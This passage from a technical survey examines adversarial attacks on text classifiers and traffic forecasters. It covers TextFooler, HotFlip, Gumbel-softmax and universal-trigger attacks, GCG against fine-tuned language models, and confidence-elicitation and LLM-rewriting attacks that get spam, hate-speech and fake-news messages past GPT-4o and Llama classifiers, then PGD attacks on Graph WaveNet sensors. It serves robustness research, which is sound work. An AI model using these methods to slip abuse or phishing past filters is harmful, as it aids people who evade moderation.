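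Readers labelled TextFooler's altered texts about as accurately as the originals, with no statistically significant difference, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' own finding. But when participants compared the altered texts with the originals, they gave them an average of only 2.47 out of 4 for preserving the meaning. Both results can be true because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably hostile. A study that measures only labelling accuracy will therefore make an attack look better than one that measures whether the meaning is preserved.

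Readers suspected alteration less often in texts where they saw grammatical errors (44.6%) than in texts where they saw none (73.0%), perhaps because real online reviews contain plenty of mistakes. Lack of clarity made them much more suspicious. They suspected 86.8% of the texts they found unclear and 25.5% of those they found very clear.

The suspicion figures may be somewhat high for typical attacks, because suspicion rose with the number of changed words. Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across different amounts of alteration, up to 40% of the words, whereas TextFooler usually changes about 6% of an IMDB review. Agreement with the original label did not depend on the number of changed words, so the sampling probably affected that result less.

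### Attackers who can afford to be noticed

All of this assumes that an adversarial text should pass for an ordinary one. Morris and colleagues, adapting earlier work on attackers' motives, describe a case where it need not. People who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and they do not mind as long as they can still read it. Spam is similar. The recipient never sees an original to compare the message with, so the message only has to convey the offer and how to accept it. Misspellings work well for this because readers correct them without effort.

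Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree, arguing that spam, phishing messages, hate speech and fake news are all aimed at people, so the text has to get past the filter and then work on the reader. An insult fails if it no longer reads as an insult, and odd vocabulary in a phishing email makes readers suspicious. They accept that the right test depends on the attacker and the system, and that human judgement matters less where no person is involved.

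Which side is right depends on what the attacker needs from the reader. Phishing and fake news depend on trust, so a reader's suspicion makes them less successful, while abuse and pirated documents need only be understood. Even for phishing, the 60% figure is probably too high, because the study's participants knew that some texts had been altered and looked for signs of it, which people reading their email usually don't do.

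A low success rate can still be enough for a real attacker. If 10.6% of attempts succeed under the strict limits, someone who tries ten unrelated messages has about a 67% chance of getting at least one through. But an average doesn't show which errors are easy to cause. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier call a real news article fake, and much harder to make it call a fake article real, which is what someone spreading false stories would want.

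Even so, high attack success rates are not a reliable measure of how well a classifier interprets text. A spam filter fails if it lets through an effective advertisement, however garbled the text. But a review classifier has not failed if it changes its answer when "riveting" becomes "baffling", and counting that as a successful attack makes the classifier look worse than it is.

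## Gradient attacks on text, and large language models as classifiers

TextFooler and the other search attacks often need hundreds of queries per text to find which words matter. An attacker with white-box access can get much of this information from a single gradient computed at the embeddings. However, a step along that gradient almost always ends at a point that doesn't match any real word's embedding, so the attacker needs a way to convert the result back to text.

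### Moving to a real word

One solution is to replace the word with a real one that lies in roughly the right direction. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried this on a network that labelled film reviews positive or negative. Its dictionary had 10,000 words, each with an embedding of 128 numbers. For a word in a review, they computed whether each of the 128 numbers should rise or fall to make the current label less likely. They then substituted the dictionary word whose difference from the original best matched that pattern, and repeated this on other words until the label changed.

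The match will be rough. If the signs behaved like coin tosses, a random word would match the gradient on about 64 of the 128 numbers, and the best of 10,000 words would match on about 86. The rule also ignores distance, so the new word may be far from the old one, where the gradient predicts the loss poorly.

The attack made the network mislabel every review in its training set by changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. The network had classified all of those reviews correctly before the attack, although its accuracy on new reviews was only 78.21%. The method has no step to preserve grammar or meaning. For example, replacing "I" with "Excellent" in "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" changed the label.

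### Estimating the effect of every swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use the gradient to compare possible swaps directly. They represent each character or word as a list with a 1 in the position of the chosen vocabulary entry and 0 everywhere else. Swapping entry *a* for entry *b* at position *i* changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

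$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The attack picks the position and the new entry that give the largest value. Like FGSM, it treats the loss as if it were a straight line. For a model that uses embeddings, the same estimate is the change in the embedding multiplied by the gradient at that position:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a)^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_i} L$$

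In this example, the review is "good film" and each word has an invented embedding of two numbers. "Good" is at (0.8, 0.1) and "decent" is at (0.5, 0.3), so replacing "good" with "decent" changes the embedding by (−0.3, +0.2). If the gradient at the first word is (−2.0, +0.5), the estimated change in loss is (−0.3 × −2.0) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.70. The table compares this with three other swaps.

| Swap | Change in embedding | Gradient at that word | Estimated change in loss |
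|---|---|---|---|
| good → decent | (−0.3, +0.2) | (−2.0, +0.5) | +0.70 |
| good → fine | (−0.1, −0.3) | (−2.0, +0.5) | +0.05 |
| film → movie | (−0.1, +0.1) | (−0.3, +0.4) | +0.07 |
| film → picture | (+0.2, −0.1) | (−0.3, +0.4) | −0.10 |

Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It starts at 0.10, which means the classifier is 90% sure the review is positive. The first swap should raise the loss to 0.80, or a probability of 45%, so the label should change. Only running the classifier on "decent film" will show whether the label changes, because a swap moves an embedding much further than a small FGSM step would, and the estimate can be badly wrong.

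The method is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model to estimate the effect of every possible swap, whereas testing each swap exactly would take a separate query. When one swap is not enough, Ebrahimi and colleagues keep the ten most promising partly altered texts and compute a new gradient for each before choosing the next change.

The main tests of HotFlip used a news classifier that reads individual characters. The attack could alter up to 10% of the characters in an article, and needed an average of 4.18% to change the label. It succeeded on more than 90% of articles, even when success required a wrong answer given with at least 90% confidence. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the predicted topic from world news to science and technology. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

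HotFlip was far less successful with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to be a close synonym of the same part of speech, and they left stop words alone. With one or two swaps, they could create adversarial examples from only 41 short film reviews, about 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. Knowing the gradient does not help much when there are few acceptable replacements. Morris and colleagues later found a similarly sharp drop in success when they tightened TextFooler's limits.

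### Turning the choice of word into probabilities

HotFlip makes its changes one at a time, whereas the attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) adjusts every position at once. It gives each position a score for every vocabulary entry and converts the scores into probabilities. At each position, the model then receives an average of all the embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. If the first word of the review above is 70% "good" and 30% "decent", its embedding is 0.7 × (0.8, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.5, 0.3) = (0.71, 0.16). The probabilities can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient methods can optimise them.

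However, a mixture that fools the model is of no use if neither "good" nor "decent" does so alone. The attack therefore has to favour mixtures that are close to single words, and it does this with a formula called the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\right)}{\sum_{v}\exp\left((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\right)}$$

Here $\Theta_{ij}$ is the score of vocabulary entry *j* at position *i*, and $g_{ij}$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Picking the entry with the highest noisy score is the same as drawing a word at random according to the probabilities. The formula is a smooth version of that draw, and the temperature *T* controls how smooth it is. If two entries have noisy scores of 2 and 1, their shares are 73% and 27% at *T* = 1, but 98% and 2% at *T* = 0.25. The optimiser therefore works on inputs that resemble real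 text and can still compute a gradient.

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) had already applied Gumbel noise to attacks on discrete data. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) later used the Gumbel-softmax to replace fragments of words and penalised visible differences.

Guo and colleagues minimise a total of three terms:

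$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\tilde{\pi})\right] + \lambda_{\mathrm{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde{\pi})$$

The first term, ℓ, falls to zero once a wrong label leads the correct one by a set margin. NLL keeps the text fluent by penalising wording to which a language model gives a low probability, and ρ uses contextual embeddings to measure how far the meaning has moved from that of the original *x*. The λ values weight these two terms. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attack draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong.

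The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG's News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, taking about 20 seconds per text. All three of the reduced accuracies are lower than those BERT-Attack achieved without access to gradients.

An attacker with a substitute model does not need the target's gradient. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, then tried samples on BERT until one worked. BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8% on AG's News after an average of 107 queries, and to 8.5% on IMDB after 116. The attacker needs only the label from each query. Jin and colleagues had much less success when they tested BERT on reviews that had fooled a recurrent network, but Guo and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 variants of each text, and GPT-2 is more like BERT than a recurrent network is.

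The optimiser can still change a text's meaning. In one news article it changed "personal computers" to "personal consumers", and the classifier changed its label from science to business. In a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, it changed "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value". The classifier no longer labelled the pair a contradiction, which is reasonable given the new wording. The average cosine similarity between original and altered texts was 0.82 for BERT on AG's News.

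### One phrase for many texts

All of these attacks build a new adversarial example for each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single phrase that would work on any text when placed in front of it. They wanted the phrase *t* that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong label $\tilde{y}$ over a whole set of texts:

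$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x))\right]$$

The search starts with a phrase such as "the the the" and improves it with HotFlip's estimate, computed from a gradient averaged over a batch of texts. An attacker needs white-box access to some model to build the trigger but not to use it, so they could share it with people who know nothing about machine learning.

For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious sentiment from their search for triggers, since putting "amazing" before a negative review would be too easy. The search produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a recurrent network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. On negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers were more effective, with one word reducing accuracy on positive reviews to 46% and ten words reducing it to 13%.

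In SNLI, a classifier decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy on pairs where it did follow from 89.49% to 0.03%, and from 90.88% to 0.50% on a model that was not used to build the trigger. Adding "championship", which is less open to the objection that it changes the meaning, also cut accuracy on these pairs to below 1% for all the models tested. Accuracy on contradictory pairs fell much less, by 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues connect the triggers to known biases in the SNLI data, which the models had learned to rely on.

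A reader would notice the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" at once, and a simple filter might too. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports effective triggers that look natural to people, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) presents further work on finding sensible phrases.

### Size and fine-tuning

Developers can use a large language model to classify text in two ways. They can fine-tune it on labelled examples, usually after giving it a new output layer with one score per category, or they can instruct it to name the category.

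The most systematic study of model size, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuned classifiers from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Its main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. GCG uses the gradient to list promising replacements for those tokens, much as HotFlip does, then keeps the best one and repeats.

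On IMDB, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of its size. Size made no difference when the task was to identify the longer of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam. Accuracy on unaltered text did not reveal these differences in robustness, since the smallest and largest Pythia models both scored at least 98% on spam.

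Results for synonym attacks are similarly mixed. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that success rates fell as models grew in two older families, T5 and OPT, with most of the drop at around a billion parameters. Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters hardly differed, and in one comparison the larger was slightly easier to fool, with an attack success rate of 26.6% compared with 23.3% for the smaller.

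Howe and colleagues found that success rates also rose smoothly with the computation spent on the attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) warns that a small search can make a defence look better than it is. Adversarial training of a text-retrieval model seemed much more helpful against a search of up to 128 steps than against a wider one of up to 512.

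Fine-tuning seems to matter at least as much as model size, and can make a classifier both more accurate and easier to fool. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained on 600 examples to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. Some had first been trained on 12,000 examples from one of the other tasks. For BERT on gender bias, this extra stage raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.8%, but it also raised the average success rate of TextFooler and a gradient-guided attack from 43.6% to 55.8%.

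Turbal and colleagues conclude that the extra stage affects larger models less. Most of their results support this, but the largest relative increase was in the large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, where attack success on political bias rose from 35.5% to 47.4%. Larger models were also not more robust without the extra stage. Average attack success across the three tasks was then 47% for BERT, 41% for the base version of RoBERTa and 56% for Gemma 2B, which has about 16 times as many parameters as base RoBERTa. Gemma's result may partly reflect a different training method, since Turbal and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added parameters in their biggest models.

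Other recent work also suggests that specialised training can make models less robust. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) found in *Decomposed Trust* that fine-tuning language models on mathematics or programming could make them more vulnerable to altered texts, while compressing them generally made them more robust. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) compared ways of using a model's internal values to classify the requests it receives. Trained classifiers were better at hard distinctions, such as telling Java from Python, but simple statistics compared with reference values for each category were usually more robust to misleading wording.

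General training to follow instructions may instead make a model more robust. In *PromptRobust* (2023), the chat version of Llama 2 was more robust than the base version. However, that experiment altered the model's instruction, while someone trying to get past a spam filter normally controls only the message.

### Classifiers that work from a prompt

Small changes chosen without feedback have little effect on large prompted models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An existing attack that makes fixed kinds of edits, such as typos and synonyms, succeeded at most 1.15% of the time. Ordinary typing errors also do limited damage. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) found that such errors lowered performance by 2.27% for the mT5 family,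 and by 3.67% and 4.27% for the larger Falcon and BLOOM models.

The results are very different when the attacker can see which changes help. Prompted models often return only an answer, so *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) asked the model how confident it was. The model made several guesses and rated each from "Lowest" to "Highest", and the attack combined these ratings into a score. It then tried synonyms for up to five words in a text, keeping any that lowered the score for the current label. The table gives the attack's success rates on Llama-3-8B.

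| Task | Accuracy before attack | Success of word swaps without feedback | Success with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 90.6% | 2.2% | 19.7% |
| AG's News | 61.6% | 0.3% | 30.7% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 60.2% | 1.7% | 45.7% |

On Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded 17.9%, 38.3% and 39.3% of the time. The high rates on StrategyQA are less impressive than they look, because a model that answers only 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly is often close to guessing, so a small change to the input can change its answer.

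The film-review rate is far below TextFooler's 86.6% against BERT, but this does not show that prompting makes a classifier robust, because TextFooler had access to exact scores and could change more than five words. Some of the successful swaps also produced poor English. One turned "a refreshingly serious look at young women" into "a blithely serious heed at young women".

Even character changes can fool large models when the attack uses a stronger search. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports success close to 100% on both BERT-type models and Llama 2 with an attack that selects the best positions to alter at each step.

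Sultana and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite the messages. It examined the likely reasons for the classifier's answer, rewrote the message to address them, and tried again if that failed, for up to eight rounds. This succeeded against GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of messages, depending on the task, at an average cost of seven cents each. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

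The attack changes much more than a few words, and another language model checked whether the meaning had survived. Sultana and colleagues reviewed a simpler version of the attack by hand and found that Llama gave high similarity scores to texts that kept only fragments of the original. The 97% was for hate speech, and if a rewrite removes the abuse, "not hateful" is the correct answer.

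## Attacks that follow a traffic forecaster's gradient

An attacker can use FGSM and PGD to change a traffic forecaster's speed readings directly, without having to turn numbers back into words. But unlike someone altering a photograph, the attacker may control only a few of the inputs and cannot know the right answer *y*, because it is a future speed.

Liu and colleagues designed their 2022 attack to address these two problems. It creates a substitute for the missing answer, uses gradients to choose which sensors to attack, and then runs PGD on only those sensors. Later studies of traffic forecasting have reused parts of the attack.

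### Stand-in labels for the future

An obvious substitute for the future is the model's own forecast, which an attacker with grey-box access can compute. On PEMS-BAY, a good model's forecasts for an hour ahead are wrong by only about 2 miles per hour on average, so they are close to the truth. But the forecast alone gives PGD nothing to work with. PGD tries to widen the gap between the forecast and the label. If the label is the forecast itself, the gap starts at or near zero, and with a squared-error loss the gradient does too. Liu and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to make what they call a surrogate label:

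$$\tilde{Y} = f_\theta(X) + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim U\left(-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{10},\, +\tfrac{\varepsilon}{10}\right)$$

Here *X* holds the last 12 readings of every sensor, $f_\theta(X)$ is the model's forecast, and *U* means that every value in the range is equally likely. Liu and colleagues rescale speeds to between 0 and 1 and set ε to 0.5. If 1 stands for 80 miles per hour, the noise is at most 4 miles per hour.

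Suppose the model forecasts 62 miles per hour at one sensor and the noise puts the stand-in label at 65. The attack then widens the gap by pushing the forecast below 62. If the noise had put the label at 59, the attack would have pushed the forecast above 62. The noise therefore largely determines the direction of the first step, and later steps tend to continue the same way. The attacker gets a wrong forecast but does not choose whether it is too high or too low.

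The attacker also has to prepare the false readings before the latest real ones arrive. Liu and colleagues therefore forecast the latest readings from earlier ones, use that forecast to calculate the changes, and then add the changes to the real readings.

### Choosing the victim sensors

To choose the victim sensors, Liu and colleagues score each one by how strongly its readings affect the loss. They first run PGD as if they could alter every sensor, then take the gradient at the altered readings $X'$. They average it over a batch of γ = 64 samples and turn the result into a score, which they call time-dependent node saliency:

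$$g = \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{\gamma}\nabla_{X'} L\left(f_\theta(X'_j), \tilde{Y}_j\right), \qquad M_i = \left\|\mathrm{ReLU}(g_i)\right\|_2$$

The list $g_i$ is sensor *i*'s part of the average gradient. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. The 10% of sensors with the highest scores become the victim sensors.

The table shows the calculation for three sensors with invented gradients at two readings each.

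| Sensor | Gradient | After ReLU | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (+0.3, +0.4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |
| B | (+0.1, −0.2) | (0.1, 0) | 0.10 |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 0) | 0 |

If the attack can alter only one sensor, it would choose A, but C is the better target. Raising both of A's readings by 0.1 should raise the loss by about 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.07, while lowering both of C's readings by 0.1 should raise it by 0.14. PGD can move a reading in either direction, so a score that ignores negative gradients can miss sensors whose readings increase the loss most when lowered.

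The scores also change with traffic, so the set of victim sensors can differ from one hour to the next. Switching sensors is easy in a simulation, but an attacker tampering with real devices would need access to every sensor the method might pick, which could be many more than 10%.

### PGD on the chosen sensors

The last stage is PGD with a mask:

$$X^{t+1} = \Pi\left(X^{t} + \alpha\, S\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_X L(f_\theta(X^{t}), \tilde{Y})\right)\right)$$

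*S* is a matrix with a 1 on its diagonal for each victim sensor and 0 everywhere else, so readings from the other sensors don't change. Π keeps each change within the budget, as before. Liu and colleagues take five steps with α = 0.1, so the change to a reading reaches the limit of 0.5 only if all five steps go in the same direction.

When they raised the budget ε from 0 to 0.9, the attack grew stronger and then slightly weaker, probably because of these settings. They kept the other settings at their defaults, and five steps of 0.1 can move a reading by at most 0.5, so the attack could not use a larger budget. Above 0.5, a higher ε only adds noise to the stand-in labels. They suggest a different explanation, that clipping the readings to the budget makes the changes less varied.

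### Results on Graph WaveNet and other forecasters

The main target was Graph WaveNet (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2019, *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling*), which was designed to learn links between sensors beyond those on the road map. It combines graph convolution with convolutions over time and produces all 12 forecasts at once. Liu and colleagues attacked it on PEMS-BAY with three levels of access. The white-box attacker used the true future speeds instead of stand-in labels. The black-box attacker built the false readings on STAWNET, a substitute forecaster with a different design. The table gives the MAE in miles per hour for forecasts an hour ahead.

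| Access | Before attack | Random sensors | Full attack | Full attack ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 2.029 | 6.15 | 6.47 | 3.2 |
| Grey-box | 1.975 | 4.99 | 6.13 | 3.1 |
| Black-box | 1.977 | 4.24 | 4.56 | 2.3 |

All of these attacked errors are well above 2.88, the error from predicting the historical average on this dataset. Knowing the real future helps the attacker only a little: the error is 6.47 with it and 6.13 without it. The comparison is not exact because Liu and colleagues retrained the model for the white-box test, but a small difference makes sense because the model's forecast is already close to the truth. Once the attack has moved the forecast a few miles per hour, a label based on the original forecast points the attack in a similar direction to the real future. Lacking access to the model weakens the attack much more than not knowing the future does.

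Liu and colleagues summarise the grey-box result as a performance degradation of 67.8%. They divide the increase in error by the error *after* the attack:

$$\frac{6.133 - 1.975}{6.133} = 67.8\%, \qquad \frac{6.133 - 1.975}{1.975} \approx 210\%$$

The second calculation divides the same increase by the clean error, which is how most people would understand a percentage rise. Both are correct, but the published percentage cannot reach 100%. It is 50% when the error doubles and 90% when it grows tenfold. The published figure also makes attacks of different strength look more alike. The white-box and black-box attacks score 68.7% and 56.7% on the published measure, but they raise the clean error by 219% and 131%.

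The false readings also affected forecasts at sensors the attacker had not touched. In a morning-peak example with randomly chosen victim sensors, Liu and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 60.4% at the victims and by up to 47.2% at their neighbours. If they calculated these figures as they did the others, the error grew to about 2.5 times its original size at the victims and up to 1.9 times at the neighbours.

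The results on METR-LA are much weaker. The error rose by 25%, from 6.35 to 7.94, and only with a version of the attack based on MIM, a variant of PGD that carries some of each step's direction into the next. Plain PGD on random sensors raised the error to 7.89, more than the full PGD attack, which raised it to 7.72.

The METR-LA model also had a high error before the attack, at 6.35. Wu and colleagues report 3.53 for Graph WaveNet an hour ahead on this dataset, and even predicting the historical average gives 4.16. The gap suggests that the model was badly trained or that the two papers measured error differently. One possible cause is missing readings, which the dataset records as zeros and most studies leave out of the average. Either way, the 25% is weak evidence of how a properly working forecaster would respond. The PEMS-BAY results do not have this problem, since the clean error of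 1.975 is close to the 1.95 that Wu and colleagues published.

On PEMS-BAY, Liu and colleagues attacked three other forecasters: STGCN, which uses convolutions over the road graph and time; ASTGCN, which adds attention, a way of weighting sensors and times by relevance; and MTGNN, which learns its own graph. They compared the full attack with eight simpler ones. Each of these used plain PGD or MIM on sensors chosen at random, by number of links (degree), by how many shortest routes pass through them (centrality), or by PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages.

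| Forecaster | Before attack | Plain PGD, random sensors | Best simpler attack | Best full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 5.53 | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.61 | 10.26 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.29 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 5.77 | 16.03 |

The full attack had no real effect on ASTGCN, but it increased MTGNN's error more than sevenfold. That increase is 87% on the published measure, so the "up to 67.8%" in the paper's abstract understates its strongest result. The results table contains at least one mistake for STGCN. It lists a root mean square error of 5.17 for both full attacks, the same as without an attack, but a root mean square error can never be lower than the MAE, which was above 9.

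The advantage of the full attack on Graph WaveNet also depends on how far ahead the model is forecasting. For forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the model's error was about the same under the full attack (3.60) as under plain PGD on random sensors (3.61). The gap was large at 30 minutes (4.66 compared with 3.43) and largest at 45 minutes (5.29 compared with 3.68), then narrowed at an hour (6.13 compared with 4.99).

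### Does it matter which sensors the attacker picks?

The full attack differs from the simpler ones in both its choice of sensors and its version of PGD, so Liu and colleagues tested the two separately on Graph WaveNet. With the masked version of PGD, attacking random sensors gave an error of 5.90 miles per hour and attacking salient sensors gave 6.13. Choosing salient sensors therefore raised the error by only about 4%, compared with about 5% in the white-box test.

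The masked version of PGD mattered far more. When Liu and colleagues kept the salient sensors but used plain PGD, the error was only 4.60, lower than the 4.99 from plain PGD on random sensors. In that comparison, choosing salient sensors weakened the attack. They describe plain PGD as altering every sensor. If so, its changes would work best together, and the attacker would lose most of them by keeping only those at the victim sensors. The masked version recalculates each step for the readings that the forecaster will receive.

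A later experiment makes choosing which sensors to attack look more useful. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, attacked an undefended Graph WaveNet through 20% of its sensors and averaged five runs. On PEMS-BAY, attacking random sensors raised the error from 1.78 to 6.42, and attacking salient ones raised it to 7.82. Choosing sensors by PageRank, centrality or degree gave errors between 6.44 and 6.46, about the same as choosing at random. On PeMS-D4, where the model forecasts flow, the error was 84.8 vehicles with random sensors and 106.2 with salient ones.

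The errors on PEMS-BAY varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.8 for random sensors and 0.7 for salient ones. A difference of 1.4 over five runs is probably real. The difference of 0.23 in the 2022 test is much smaller than that variation, and Liu and colleagues report no spread for it, so it could be due to chance.

Choosing sensors by saliency had no consistent advantage in the newest study. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, attacked Graph WaveNet and STGCN through five sensors and measured the error at those sensors. Choosing the sensors with the most links, which can be identified from a road map alone, gave the largest error in three of four tests. Random sensors gave the largest error in the fourth test, which used Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, with an error of 7.0 compared with 6.3 for salient sensors. Random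 choice beat saliency in three of the four tests. The exception was STGCN on METR-LA, where the error was 38.3 for salient sensors and 29.7 for random ones.

Zhang's saliency score uses the absolute value of the gradient, so this result cannot be explained by negative gradients being ignored. The attacker's aim is a more likely explanation. Liu, Zhang and Liu altered 65 sensors and measured the error over the whole network, where it helps to find sensors that influence many others. At a sensor under attack, much of the damage comes from its own false readings, so its influence on other sensors matters less. Gradient-based selection therefore seems useful for raising the network's average error by attacking many sensors, but no study here shows that a small, local attack needs it.

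### A budget 16 times larger than for images

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as imperceptible to people, a phrase from work on images. But their budget of 0.5 is about 16 times the usual image budget of 8/255. If the scale runs from 0 to 80 miles per hour, the attacker can lower a reading from 65 to 25.

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use the standard image budgets of 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet, which earlier researchers kept small so that the correct label should stay the same. Even 8/255 may be too large for an attack meant to escape notice. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls it unrealistically strong because simple detection methods found nearly all of the altered images.

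The comparison is slightly misleading because the traffic attack changes far fewer values. On PEMS-BAY it alters about 33 sensors with 12 readings each, or 396 values, and the changes can add up to 198. An image attack can change all 3,072 values of a small picture, but only by 0.031 each, for a total of 96. The traffic budget is therefore 16 times as large per value but only about twice as large in total.

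A large budget is also easier to justify for traffic than for images, because a false reading doesn't change the right answer. The reading only has to look believable, and ε is a poor measure of that. Zhang argues that an attacker who controls a sensor can report any speed the hardware allows, but must avoid values that clash with nearby sensors or with the sensor's own recent readings. A budget of 0.5 allows many such clashes, so results at that budget show how a forecaster responds to false data that no one has checked.

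### A bound on the damage

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far any attack within the budget can move the forecasts:

$$\left\|Z^{(L)} - Z'^{(L)}\right\|_2^2 \le (\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta$$

- $Z^{(L)}$ and $Z'^{(L)}$ are the model's outputs for the real and the altered readings. The left side is the sum of the squared differences between them.
- *L* is the number of layers in the model.
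- λ is an upper limit on the size of the weight matrix in any layer.
- β is the most by which the activation function, the non-linear step in each layer, can stretch a difference between two values. For ReLU it is 1.
- *C* is the largest number of neighbours that any sensor has in the graph.
- ε is the perturbation budget, and η is the number of victim sensors.

The proof follows a change through the layers. At the input, each of the η victim sensors contributes at most ε² to the sum of squared differences. In the next layer, each sensor adds values from up to *C* neighbours, and the square of a sum of *C* numbers can be up to *C* times the sum of their squares. Each sensor also sends its value to up to *C* others, so the same difference can count *C* times. Together these effects can multiply the total by up to *C*², the weights by up to λ², and the activation function by up to β². Repeating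 this for *L* layers gives the formula.

The bound turns out to be too loose to use. Take λ = β = 1, *C* = 10 and *L* = 3, with the experiment's ε = 0.5 and η = 33:

$$(1 \times 1 \times 10)^{6} \times 0.25 \times 33 = 8{,}250{,}000$$

Spread over the 325 sensors of PEMS-BAY, this allows a typical forecast to shift by about 159 on a scale where all speeds lie between 0 and 1, which is more than 12,000 miles per hour. The grey-box attack actually moved forecasts by 9.7 miles per hour (root mean square change), which gives a left side of about 5.

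These example values are not especially pessimistic. PEMS-BAY has 2,369 links between 325 sensors, so the average sensor has about 7 neighbours and some have more. Graph WaveNet also learns a second set of links, whose formula gives every pair of sensors a weight above zero. Counting those links raises *C* to 325 and the bound to about 10¹⁶.

The formula also assumes that ε limits the combined change to a sensor's readings. In the experiments, ε limits each reading separately, so the 12 readings of a victim sensor can contribute 12ε² instead of ε². Correcting for this would raise the first result from 8 million to 99 million.

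The bound is loose mostly because it counts neighbours but ignores their weights. Graph convolution often takes an average, so a false reading from one of ten equally weighted neighbours shifts the average by only a tenth of the error. In the proof, the whole error passes through and can then grow at the next layer. The theorem shows that the damage is finite and that the limit rises with the budget, the number of victim sensors and the number of links, but an operator cannot use it to determine whether a particular forecaster is safe.

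### Attacks through one sensor or five

Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun (2021), in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, had already tried to disrupt a forecaster through a single sensor. They also needed a substitute for the unknown future traffic, but they used the opposite of the expected state, such as a jam where traffic would probably flow freely. The attack pulls the forecast towards that state. Because the forecast starts far from this target, the attack avoids the zero gradient that the later method needs noise to fix.

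A genetic search found the weakest sensor. The effects of altering that one sensor's readings spread to a large part of the network.

Local damage can still be serious, and an average over the whole network can hide it. Zhang ran a 30-step PGD attack with ε = 0.5 on five connected sensors along a road and measured the error only at those five. The forecasters include Li and colleagues' recurrent model DCRNN and two attention-based models, STTN and STAGGCN. The table gives the MAE in miles per hour before and after the attack.

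| Forecaster | METR-LA | PEMS-BAY |
|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 4.0 → 8.8 | 1.9 → 6.1 |
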